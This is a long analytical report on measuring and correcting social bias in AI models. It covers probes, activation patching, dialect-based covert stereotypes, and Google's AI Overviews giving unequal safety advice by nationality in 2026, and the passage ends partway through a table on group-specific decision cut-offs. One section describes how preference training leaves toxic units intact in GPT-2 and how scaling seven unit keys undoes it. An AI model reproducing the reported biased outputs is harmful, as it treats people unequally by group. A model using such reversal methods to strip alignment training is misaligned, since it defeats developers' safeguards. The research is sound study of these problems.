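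The correction worked well by the researchers' own test. They had a program generate 150 analogies to "she" and "he", and ten people judged each one. At least half the judges saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the correction and in 6% after it. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the corrected ones completed it with "physician". The corrected vectors also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of word similarity.

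This method edits the vectors after training and before another program uses them. It is a precursor of output correction, but it acts at a deeper level than an output filter.

The invented example also shows a weakness of the method. The correction lowers the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist", again a product of their vectors, only from 0.87 to 0.80, so the two words are still close neighbours. In the real vectors the change is usually smaller. The average occupation leans only 0.08 to one side, so gender contributes about 0.006 to the similarity between two typical occupations. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew of this problem and called it indirect bias. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", arguably because people associate both receptionists and softball with women. The correction improved this example, but they had no good way to measure indirect bias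 across the whole vocabulary.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found several ways to recover gender bias from corrected word vectors. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and took the 500 words that had leaned most female and the 500 that had leaned most male. A standard program, given no information about gender, sorted the corrected vectors into two groups that matched the words' original leanings in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before the correction. The researchers also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. This count correlated with the word's own original leaning at 0.686, down from 0.741. Finally, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. It was right 88.88% of the time, down from 98.25%, where guessing would give 50%.

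These tests probably overstate how much stereotype remained. The words that leaned most female included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those that leaned most male included "rookie" and "training camp". A program can tell clothing and childcare from sport without any gender information, and vectors that made this impossible would be useless. But the danger that worried Gonen and Goldberg is real, because a program that learns from past hiring decisions to prefer men's CVs can pick up the same preference from neighbouring words, even when individual words no longer lean towards "he" or "she".

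Gonen and Goldberg ran the same tests on word vectors from a different method, which intervenes during training. It concentrates gender information in one number of each vector, which users can then drop. The classifier still recovered words' original gender leaning 96.53% of the time. Intervening earlier did not help because the method relied on the same narrow definition of bias.

### Probes in language models

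A language model's internal activity for a word changes with the sentence around it, so the word has no fixed vector to examine. Researchers instead train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as gender from that activity. A probe's accuracy can be misleading because the probe may have memorised its training examples. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) used a score that also depends on how quickly the probe learns.

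The probe trains on a small share of the examples and predicts the gender in the next share, then trains on both and predicts the next, until it has covered them all. The loss for each prediction is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the right gender. With two genders, blind guessing gives a loss of 1 bit per person. The score, called compression, is the loss from guessing divided by the probe's loss. A score of 4 means a loss of a quarter of a bit per person, which corresponds to giving the right gender a probability of about 84%.

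Orgad and colleagues worked with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that people use more to classify text than to write it. They added a final layer that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography, and trained the whole system on different versions of the data. To measure bias in the predictions, they calculated how much more often the system correctly identified the occupation of women than of men in each occupation, and correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. A correlation of 0 would mean that the system's errors did not follow the stereotype.

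They then froze RoBERTa and retrained only the final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. If the earlier training had removed the bias from RoBERTa itself, retraining this one layer should not bring it all back.

| Training data | Gender compression | Bias in predictions | Bias after retraining the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
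| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Balancing the data more than halved the bias in the predictions, but most of it returned after the retraining. Orgad and colleagues call this correction largely cosmetic. They confirmed this by training only the final layer on the balanced data. The correlation was then just 0.15, even though RoBERTa itself had not changed.

That result supports the critics, because anyone who reuses the model for another task may get the bias back. It also supports a company that keeps the corrected layer in place, since its users get the fairer predictions. The last row of the table is also a problem for the critics, because removing names and gendered words had a much larger effect inside RoBERTa but barely reduced the bias in its predictions. After the retraining, that bias was no lower than with balanced data.

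On a second task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as one about a physician who hired a secretary, the correction reduced bias both in the model's internal representations and in its outputs. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training sentences lowered gender compression, the internal measure, from 1.98 to 1.50. The gap in performance between stereotypical sentences and their opposites fell from 6.63 points to 2.30, and rose only to 3.67 when the researchers retrained the final layer on the original data.

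Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used the same kind of probe to compare methods for correcting the language model itself. Some of these methods act from the start of pre-training. Others, which the paper calls "post-hoc", train a finished model further, so this report counts them as post-training, not post-processing. One post-hoc method uses more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. It improved the smaller version of BERT, a model of the same type as RoBERTa, on all three of the paper's bias tests. On one test, the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype fell from 58.02% to 57.25%, where 50% is ideal. But gender compression in the model's last layer rose from 23.47 to 24.63.

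The paper emphasizes its striking finding that the correction made outputs look fairer while the model encoded more gender information. The increase was tiny, measured by a fall in the number of bits the probe used per person from 0.043 to 0.041. The safer conclusion is that the extra training failed to remove the information.

In the larger version of BERT, pre-training from scratch on text with altered gendered words reduced compression from 23.08 to 11.98, while training the finished model further on such text reduced it only to 20.34. This favours intervening early, as Biderman and colleagues would expect. But even pre-training from scratch, the best method in the study, left gender easy to detect. At a compression of 11.98, the probe still typically gave the right gender a probability of about 94%, compared with 97% for the uncorrected model.

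### Information that a model holds but may not use

Whether any of this is bias depends on how the model uses the information. The biographies contain words such as "she" and "husband", which reveal gender to any reader. Orgad and colleagues also tested a RoBERTa with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the probe scored 5.61, higher than for the version trained on the original biographies. The gender that a probe detects may therefore come from the input text rather than from a learned stereotype. A model that generates text also needs this information to continue "Maria put on" with "her coat".

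Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define bias as gender information beyond what a probe can extract from a model with random weights. This baseline accounts for gendered words in the input, but a model that correctly encodes a woman's gender still counts as biased. Their other experiments suggest that the amount of gender information depends on the task. When they trained the models to predict occupations, gender compression, their probe-based measure of this information, dropped sharply, in many cases below the level for random weights. They suspect that much of the bias in such systems comes from the added final layer.

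To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports an early test on a small model of an older design. Changing the gender information in the model's input word vectors also changed its bias on later tasks. This is evidence that the gender information contributes to the bias, at least for that layer of that model.

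### How preference training bypassed toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined how preference training changes a model that produces toxic text. They used GPT-2 medium, which is very small by current standards. Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 units, and each unit has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model's activity resembles the key, the unit adds its value to the activity, which makes certain words more probable. Using a probe for toxicity, the researchers found units whose values make swear words and insults more probable. Subtracting one of these values from the activity in the last layer made the model's text less toxic, which showed that the units contributed to the toxicity.

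The researchers then trained the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations to prefer the harmless ones. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic units were almost unchanged. Training had made very small changes to many other weights. Together, these changes moved the model's activity away from the patterns that activate the toxic units, so those units switched on less often.

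Lee and colleagues could easily undo the training. They multiplied the keys of just seven toxic units by ten, which made those units respond to a wider range of activity. Toxicity rose to 0.458, and the model's text was otherwise as good as before. They suspect this was possible because preference training normally penalizes a model for straying from the original model's probabilities. The penalty preserves what the model learned in pre-training, including what the developer wanted to remove.

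This result is mainly of historical interest as evidence about bias in current chatbots. It concerns swearing and insults more than associations about groups, and developers now train far larger models on much more data. It did establish that a model can behave better while retaining the mechanisms that produce bad behavior. The correction is still somewhat harder to undo than a filter, because reversing it in this way requires finding the right units first.

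### Following bias through training

Yahia and colleagues have done the most extensive study of when bias enters a model and how later training affects it. They evaluated more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. Most of the evidence on timing comes from the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, whose developers released checkpoints from pre-training to the finished assistant.

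The bias test used pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A model with no preference would score 50%.

In the smallest OLMo 2, the score rose most steeply in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pre-training, while the model was learning basic English. It then levelled off, and post-training changed the overall score little. The researchers counted how often the words in each pair occur close together in samples of the training text. As one would expect from next-word prediction, these associations predicted the model's preferences from step 2,000 onwards, though not at the start. This held even after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length.

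Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to intervene during pre-training. The timing supports this, but their other experiments show how little is known about how to intervene. They compared 25 models that differed only in the recipe for their training text. The scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on one set of sentence pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on another. Leaving out text from Reddit, a source that Bender, Gebru and colleagues had criticised, brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both sets but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two sets. Choosing a different mixture of web text does not seem to be enough, though none of these recipes was designed to reduce bias, and one that was might do better.

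### Activation patching

A stable score does not show that the inside of the model stayed the same, since post-training could have replaced one mechanism with another that gives similar results. Yahia and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another to see whether that activity causes a behaviour. They applied it to sentences about gender, race and professions, in three steps:

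1. In the clean run, the model reads both sentences of a pair, and the program records its activity at every word and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent the group, such as "Italy", so that the model largely loses the cue for the stereotype.
3. In the patched run, the program repeats the corrupted run but restores the clean activity at one word and one layer.

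The program measures the model's preference in each run as the average log-probability per token of the stereotyped sentence minus that of the other sentence. The effect of a patch is the share of the lost preference that it brings back:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

An effect of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means none. Before post-training, OLMo 2's preference for gender stereotypes was 0.241 in the clean run and 0.145 in the corrupted run. Restoring the activity for the group word in the first layer recovered 70% of the difference, raising the preference to about 0.212. That activity therefore helps cause the preference, which a probe alone could not have shown.

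In the decisive experiment, the researchers recorded the clean activity in a base model, which had not gone through post-training, and copied it into the corrupted run of the assistant built from that model. They also did the reverse. If post-training had changed how the model encodes the group, activity from the other model should have worked poorly, but it worked almost as well as the model's own. For the group word in the first layer, the recovered share differed by at most 0.024 across three model families, three kinds of bias and both directions, and none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The first layer is an easy test because activity there is still close to the model's stored numbers for the word, but the later layers showed similar patterns.

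The strength of the preferences changed modestly, as the changes from base model to assistant show:

| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% | −2.6% | +14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% | −4.0% | +9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% | −1.8% | −8.9% |

Most of these changes could be noise. For example, the 95% interval for Llama's fall in profession bias runs from −19.6% to +2.1%. Only three of the nine intervals exclude zero, those for the two rises for OLMo 2 and the rise in profession bias for Qwen. So post-training strengthened the preference for the stereotype in the three cases where it had a clear effect.

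The measure may also count preferences that have nothing to do with the group, because the stereotyped word is sometimes just the more likely word. When the researchers scrambled the group word, OLMo 2 kept 0.145 of its gender preference of 0.241, or 60%. Some of that may remain because the noise didn't completely erase the cue, or because other words in the sentence gave it away. This affects how to read OLMo 2's 14.1% rise in profession bias. Its preference rose by 0.028, but the part that disappeared when the researchers scrambled the profession rose by only 0.004, so most of the increase would have appeared whatever profession the sentence named.

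Patching thus only partly answers the main objection to probes. It shows that the activity matters for the model's preference, but that preference is between ready-made sentences, not answers to a user's question. Post-training teaches a model to answer questions, so its effects may appear mainly when the model is asked one. Thaler and colleagues, who tested the post-trained versions of an earlier OLMo with questions, found much larger changes. Yahia and colleagues tried a multiple-choice test, but the smaller models tended to pick the same letter whatever the question. The models they patched also had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots. Their results are good evidence that ordinary post-training leaves the old associations in small models, but weak evidence about how large assistants answer users' questions.

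### When post-training changes the representation

In *Aligned but Blind*, a study of larger models, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that post-training altered the representation of race, though not in a way that its developers would have wanted. They compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, using 9,232 prompts they wrote about the words "black" and "white". In the explicit prompts, they asked the model whether it agreed that one of the words goes with something bad, such as guilt or a revolver. In the implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the two words with items such as "revolver" and "wallet". Implicit bias appears in a model's choices or associations even though the model rejects it when asked directly.

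Post-training cut the share of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.13%. But on implicit prompts, the share of answers that paired "black" with the negative item rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with 50% for random pairing.

The researchers argue that the post-trained model interprets "black" and "white" as colours when the prompt is ambiguous, so it doesn't apply what it has learned about avoiding racism. They tested this by patching Llama 3 8B, a smaller model from the same family. They gave it a question about whether a placeholder refers to race or colour, and replaced the activity at the placeholder with activity for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts. Their score is the resulting change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race".

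The post-trained model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompts mentioned colour outright (0.189). The base model scored −0.022, favouring neither meaning. When the prompts used first names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model scored −0.345, which clearly indicates a racial meaning. To test whether reading "black" and "white" as colours contributes to the biased pairings, the researchers inserted activity from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the implicit prompts. The share of biased pairings in the 8B model then fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

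So post-training can change what a model represents. But racial bias probably did not grow as much as the headline figures suggest. If the model treats "black" as a colour, it may pair the word with "revolver" because many revolvers are black, and with guilt because of an old symbolism of dark and light. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is defensible for text that people will read, but it is a poor measure of what the model associates with Black people. When the 70B model's prompts used names, which leave little doubt about race, 38.5% of its pairings after post-training were biased, below the 50% expected by chance.

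Some of the apparent growth in implicit bias may also just be the assistant answering more consistently, because a base model isn't trained to follow instructions, and haphazard answers would pull its results towards 50% on both kinds of prompt. The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, which can turn a slight preference into a nearly unanimous result. The 8B model, in which they looked for the mechanism, still gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts after post-training. Safeguards that fail to switch on are therefore an odd explanation for its implicit bias, since they did so little on questions that were openly about race.

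The conflict with Yahia and colleagues is smaller than it appears, because their test could not have detected this effect. A sentence about Italy has no second meaning for the model to switch to. Neither study suggests that post-training erased the associations. Sun and colleagues' prompts with names indicate that the 70B model can suppress a racial pairing when it represents the words as racial, and that the same training gives much less protection when the wording is ambiguous.

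## Bias that appears only when outputs are compared

A French comedian known as Alicia C'est Tout typed into Google, in French, that she was alone with an Italian. In an AI-written summary above the search results, Google told her to enjoy the Italian charm, but to listen to her intuition if she did not feel safe. When she repeated the search with "Algerian" in place of "Italian", the second sentence of the new summary was advice to call 17, the French police number, or text 114 if she felt in danger or needed immediate help. She posted a video of both searches on 23 August 2026, and Saliou (2026) quoted both answers in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, written for the French technology site Next.

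Neither quoted passage is offensive on its own. The one about the Algerian makes no claim about Algerians, and it would be good advice for a woman who felt threatened. The one about the Italian also mentions safety. The bias is in the difference between the passages, and a filter that checks one text at a time doesn't compare them.

### Google's AI search in August 2026

The complaints had begun in English a few days earlier. People who searched "I'm alone with an African" got summaries, which Google calls AI Overviews, with advice to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. A Reddit user noticed the pattern, and Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, confirmed it on 20 August and got a similar answer about an Indian. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman,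 police for an Algerian*, reports that the same search about a Briton produced a suggestion to make tea.

That evening Bhaskar Mitra, who studies search systems, saw an Instagram post about the query "am alone with a muslim" and reproduced the hostile answer. Replacing "muslim" with "Christian" or "hindu" did not seem to have the same effect. Mitra warns in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026) that results almost certainly vary by place, time and user, and that Google may also be sampling from its model's possible answers.

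Random variation between outputs can look like bias, because people post the pairs that look worst. Suppose the summary contained a prominent warning 30% of the time, whatever the man's nationality. Someone who searched once for each man would get a warning only about the Algerian in 21% of attempts (0.3 × 0.7), and a warning only about the Italian equally often. If thousands of people tried this, many would get screenshots that appeared to show bias, even though the system treated both men alike.

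The overall pattern is hard to explain by chance, because the answers kept favouring the same groups. Testers working in two languages got warnings about Africans, Indians, Pakistanis and Algerians, and friendly answers about Britons and Italians. There were exceptions, such as a search about a Haitian, which produced a reminder that a person's origin made no difference to the situation.

Saliou also tried variations of the sentence on the Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude. All three favoured the Western nationalities she tested over several African ones, to varying degrees. They also presented Roma as dangerous from the outset, which she attributes to how common anti-Roma racism is. Imperatrice (2026) also repeated the experiment on several models for the French site Numerama, in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*.

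Only Gemini responded directly to the bare statement in Next's test. ChatGPT and Claude needed a question, and a question such as "what should I do?" may suggest that something is wrong. So the test is a poor way to rank the three companies. It works better for comparing nationalities within one chatbot, as long as the rest of the wording stays the same.

### Google's explanation and its fix

Google replied to the complaints on X on 20 August, agreeing that the results "are not what they should be" and promising improvements. It also said that the answers depended on the exact search and that the problem was not specific to one group. The French video came three days later, so at least some users were still getting unequal answers after Google had begun work.

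*Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (Drecksler, 2026) summarises the more specific explanation the company gave Futurism, Tangermann and Christian's publication: the word "alone" had set off a safety flag. That may well be true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the searches about a Briton and an Italian contained the same word. Either the flag also responded to the nationality, or the model wrote different things once the flag was set off, or something else in the system treated the two searches differently.

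One result partly supports Google. After Futurism contacted the company, searches that named a nationality began to return neutral answers, but a search about someone from Virginia Beach, an American city, still returned the warning. That result is hard to attribute to an ethnic stereotype, but a poorly designed safeguard could produce it. A safeguard meant for people in danger may also have contributed to the original unequal treatment.

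By 26 August, HuffPost found that the original prompts no longer gave the same results. Hajdari reports that Gemini asked for more context or answered in general terms. The answers had changed within a week of Google's reply, but Google's public explanation does not show whether the cause was a new instruction, a list of nationalities exempt from the flag, an output filter or further training.

The speed suggests something lighter than training a new model, and the unevenness suggests a narrow correction, because outputs about nationalities improved before outputs about Virginia Beach did. Neither clue is decisive. Further training can also be narrow, since InstructGPT's bias against Muslims returned when Hemmatian and colleagues put names in the prompts.

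Differences were still appearing in Russian five weeks later. Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported on 2 October that the summary about being alone with a Belarusian mentioned kindness, humour and ways to spend time together. The summary for an Avar, from a people of Dagestan in southern Russia, treated the situation as potentially dangerous and advised going somewhere busy or seeking help. The one for a Ukrainian recommended personal boundaries and neutral topics. The site receives money from Russia's digital ministry, and relations with Ukrainians are a contentious subject in Russia, so its selection of examples warrants some caution.

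Life.ru also described a change in late September. The answer about an Uzbek had changed from warnings of possible danger to remarks about hospitality and traditions. This is a clear improvement for Uzbeks, but the new answer still bases expectations of a man on his nationality. A filter for hostile language would accept it, just as it would accept the answer about an Italian's charm.

Such differences may also come from the web pages that AI Overviews draw on, since the text the model receives can vary with the search. In July 2026, users compared Google's answer on whether it is acceptable to want only a white doctor with its answer on wanting only a Black one. Google blamed the websites behind the answer, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). Google still chose to turn those pages into an answer under its own name, but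 if they caused the difference, neither a fairer model nor a filter for slurs would necessarily have removed it.

### What a comparison can detect

A developer could have prevented the warning about the Algerian without comparing outputs at the time of the search. A program that reads both the question and the answer could block emergency numbers unless the user has given some sign of danger. Applied to every nationality, this rule would remove most of the difference in treatment. A program that judges one output at a time can therefore prevent some unequal treatment.

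Developers have trouble knowing which rule to write. Before August, a developer who read only the Algerian answer had little reason to think that police numbers were a sign of prejudice. Comparing the answers showed which feature mattered. A rule against emergency numbers would also miss the next difference, which might be in how often the model recommends coffee or how soon it mentions safety.

To measure such a difference, a researcher changes only the group named in the prompt, runs each version many times and counts how often some feature appears in the answers. If a warning appears with probability *p* for one nationality and *q* for another, the difference is *p* − *q*. Neither probability can be estimated from a filter's judgment of a single answer. Even a perfect record of the answers users received might not help much, because people who ask about Algerians may ask different questions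 from people who ask about Italians.

The number of runs depends heavily on the size of the gap. For the usual statistical test, with a threshold of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher needs roughly this many runs for each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

If warnings appear in 50% of answers about Algerians and 20% of answers about Italians, 36 runs for each group are enough to detect the difference. If the rates are 6% and 3%, it takes about 745 runs for each group. A user with a phone can find the first gap in an afternoon. The second would probably go unnoticed, although a service that handled a million such searches about each group would send 30,000 more warnings about Algerians than about Italians.

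The count also depends on choosing the right feature. Both French answers mentioned safety, so a program that checked only for that would have scored them as equal. A program that checked for police numbers would have found a difference but missed the contrast between charm and danger that made people angry.

### Dialect and covert stereotypes

Researchers had used such controlled comparisons well before the Google episode. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared how language models respond to African American English and to standard American English. They examined what models infer about people who speak African American English, whereas Sap and colleagues had studied classifiers that judged the dialect itself offensive.

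The researchers used about 2,000 pairs of texts with the same meaning, based on tweets. One text might begin "I be so happy when I wake up" and the other "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a sentence about a person who says it, and measured the probability of various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. The adjectives came from psychological studies, beginning in 1933, that asked Americans to describe ethnic groups.

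The score for each adjective is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after the African American English text to its probability after the standard text, averaged over the pairs. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the African American English text and 0.001 after the standard text, the score for that pair is ln 2, or 0.69. A score of zero means that the dialect makes no difference. The score can be high even if the model never writes "lazy", so a filter might detect nothing.

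When the researchers named the race, the newer models produced positive associations. GPT-4's strongest associations with Black people included "intelligent" and "ambitious". When dialect was the only cue, its strongest associations included "aggressive" and "rude". The models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded from people, and most closely resembled those recorded before the civil rights movement.

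Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models for decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the crime was murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

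These gaps are large for a difference in grammar, but a handful of verdicts would not reveal them. By the formula above, reliably detecting the gap in death sentences would take about 1,200 independently drawn verdicts for each dialect. A filter could easily block an alarming word like "death", but there are no grounds for rejecting "convict" or "acquit", since those are the two answers requested.

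GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, expressed much more favourable overt stereotypes than GPT-3, which was not, but the covert stereotypes did not clearly improve. Larger models likewise showed better overt attitudes but no improvement in covert ones. The first result supports Piantadosi's suspicion about ChatGPT. It also counts against treating post-training as the obvious alternative to filters, since training on human feedback changes the model's weights and still did not clearly improve the covert stereotypes.

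The experiment had models decide a murder case from a tweet, which no court does, so it doesn't show how a model would weigh dialect against evidence. The models are also old. The experiment's lasting contribution is its method, which keeps the content fixed and removes the word that would identify race as the topic.

### Passing an explicit test and failing a comparative one

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use on people. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words when, say, female names share a key with words about family, and again when they share one with words about careers. Faster sorting suggests a stronger association between the categories that share a key. A chatbot's response time means little, so Bai and colleagues used its choices instead.

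They gave the model two names or group labels and a list of words, and asked it to write one of the two after each word. Suppose the names are Julia and Ben, and the list has ten words about home and ten about work. The bias score is the share of home words among the words assigned to Julia, plus the share of work words among those assigned to Ben, minus 1. If the model gives Julia eight home words and one work word, and Ben two home words and nine work words, the score is 8/9 + 9/11 − 1, or 0.71. A score of 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype, 0 means no association, and −1 means a perfect match with the reverse of the stereotype.

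The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4 and versions of Claude 3, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Developers had trained all eight to avoid biased statements. Models that did well on existing tests of explicit bias still tended to pair the words according to stereotypes, such as men with science and Black people with weapons. Each line of output, such as "salary, Ben", is harmless on its own, and the bias score can be calculated only from the whole list.

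In a second test, Bai and colleagues had the models make decisions about two people at once, because psychologists have found that comparing two candidates reveals implicit bias better than judging each one separately. The models were more likely to recommend people with Caucasian names for supervisory posts and people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical ones. They suggested that women study humanities and men study science. The word associations predicted these decisions better than an older measure based on the numbers models use to represent words.

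This design puts both people in one output, so a filter could in principle detect that the man got the science course. But one of the two has to get it, and in a fair set of answers the man would get it about half the time. A filter that rejected every such answer would reverse the inequality.

A forced choice can also exaggerate a weak preference if the program always takes the most probable answer, as in Sun and colleagues' test. Repeated sampling would show that the preference is slight. Real uses can resemble either case, because some companies run models at settings that nearly always return the most probable answer and others do not.

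### Reasoning, other languages and unexpected directions

Newer models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Lee and Lai (2026), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, used the length of that reasoning as a substitute for human response time. They had five models do sorting tasks that either matched or contradicted a common association, and counted the reasoning tokens. Four used more tokens when the task contradicted the association.

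Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite. Lee and Lai linked this to how often the model discussed bias and stereotypes while reasoning. A task that paired women with family could lead it to deliberate at length about whether the pairing was appropriate, while the reverse pairing raised no such concern. On that reading, the extra tokens came from the training against bias, and someone who only counted tokens would have gotten the direction of the bias wrong.

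The final answers in such a test can be identical, so an output filter has nothing to correct. The difference may not have harmed anyone either, except perhaps through a slightly longer wait. The result is useful mainly as a caution to researchers that, although a difference between two conditions indicates that a model processed them differently, they have to look at the content to find out why.

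StereoTales, a 2026 study by the AI safety company Giskard, tested 23 models in ten languages, including models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. All 23 reproduced harmful associations, according to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026), which linked the study to the Google episode and described the problem as harder to evaluate, explain and control than it seems. This doesn't establish that the models are equally bad, or that any one association leads to unfair decisions. But testing in several languages matters because a company that checks its corrections only in English could miss what Life.ru's readers saw.

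Most of these tests check whether a model reproduces a stereotype that researchers already know. GAMA-Bench (2026) instead compared how ten models judged men and women for matched conduct, and found that they judged the men more harshly. A filter trained on insults to women would be unlikely to flag a harsh judgment of a man, and a test that counted only cases in which women fared worse could miss the main effect.

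Suppose that, in 100 matched cases, a model is harsher on the man in 30, harsher on the woman in 10 and equally harsh on both in 60. Counting only the cases where it is harsher on the woman would give a 10% rate of bias against women. Counting both directions gives a net difference of 20 points against men. Thaler and colleagues found something similar with occupations. Preference training led OLMo to over-represent women in most of them. It is unclear whether overcorrection also explains the harsher verdicts on men, since a model could have learned from its training text that the same conduct is worse in a man.

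The most recent evidence on the leading chatbots is also the crudest. It comes from journalists who in August tested the services people were using. The controlled studies by Hofmann, Bai and their colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. The journalists' results make it unlikely that the problem has disappeared, but they are a poor basis for estimating its size.

### When a difference is not prejudice

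One objection to association tests is that they measure only which words occur together. A model trained on millions of sentences will link "wedding" with women's names more than with men's, and if it is asked to sort words into two columns with no other guidance, that link is almost the only thing it can use. Likewise, people who take the test are quicker to pair pleasant words with flowers than with insects, and nobody considers that unjust.

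The objection is strong against tests that rely on word lists alone. It also affects any test that uses "black" and "white" as labels, because Sun and colleagues found that a post-trained model can read them as colours. Lee and Lai's measure has a similar problem with task difficulty, since a model may need more words to work through a pairing simply because it is unfamiliar. So a high score on an association test is best treated as a reason to look for unequal treatment rather than as an instance of it.

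The objection that such differences only reflect word statistics is much weaker when the model makes decisions. If a model convicts speakers of one dialect more often than speakers of another, word statistics may well explain the bias, but they don't excuse it. The verdict is biased because a pattern in what other people wrote counted against the defendant.

Some differences are reasonable. A model should give a pregnant woman different medical advice than a man, and give a user in France the French emergency number. The two questions about doctors are harder. A Black patient who has faced prejudice from white doctors may have a reason for the preference that does not apply in the same way to a white patient, so identical answers would not necessarily be fair. But a patient of any race might have had a bad experience, and a careful response could be to ask about that instead of assuming it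 from race.

Judging a man more harshly can sometimes be reasonable too. If he shoves someone, the act might be more dangerous because men are stronger on average, although a description of the injury would be better evidence. His strength is irrelevant if he lies about a bill.

Even if crime rates differ between groups, that usually wouldn't justify a cautious assistant in giving different advice about the Algerian man. Suppose one man in 10,000 from one group would attack a woman in that situation, and two in 10,000 from another. The second risk is twice the first, but the difference is only one in 10,000, and any sensible threshold for calling the police would lead to the same advice in both cases. Information about the particular man, such as a threat he has just made, would change the risk far more than his nationality could.

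A better defence of Google's system is that women who type that they are alone with an Algerian may be frightened more often than women who type the same thing about an Italian. A model that had learned this would be responding to the user's likely fear, not judging the man. That is an understandable reason for the difference, and withholding help from a frightened person could be a serious mistake. But the fear may come from prejudice, and a summary that responds with police numbers gives every other user a reason to feel it. Asking for more context, as Gemini did after the fix, would help a woman in real danger more slowly but would not require the system to guess from a nationality.

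## When correcting outputs can equalise treatment

A lender or an employer eventually has to accept or reject each applicant, whereas a chatbot that can't tell whether a user is in danger can ask for more context. Having to accept or reject makes unequal treatment easier to define and correct. If the company knows each applicant's group and can find out which past applicants were qualified, it can correct the model's outputs to give qualified people in every group the same chance of acceptance, without changing the model. The critics' conclusion that developers should correct the model therefore doesn't follow for decisions like these.

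### Separate cut-offs for each group

Suppose a model gives every applicant a score, and the employer accepts everyone above a cut-off. Groups A and B each contain 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants. With a single cut-off, the employer accepts 80 of the qualified applicants in group A but only 60 in group B. The employer can lower the cut-off for group B until 80 of its qualified applicants are accepted too, without changing the model or its scores.

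Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out the theory of this correction. They call its goal equal opportunity:

P(accepted | qualified, group A) = P(accepted | qualified, group B)

The bar means "given that". A cruder goal, demographic parity, ignores qualifications and requires the same acceptance rate in each group. A company could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. And if a larger share of one group were qualified, demographic parity would rule out accepting all the qualified applicants and rejecting the rest, which equal opportunity always allows.

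The lower cut-off also lets in more unqualified people. With invented figures for them, the example looks like this:

| | Qualified accepted | Unqualified accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Group B, same cut-off as A | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Group B, lower cut-off | 80 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

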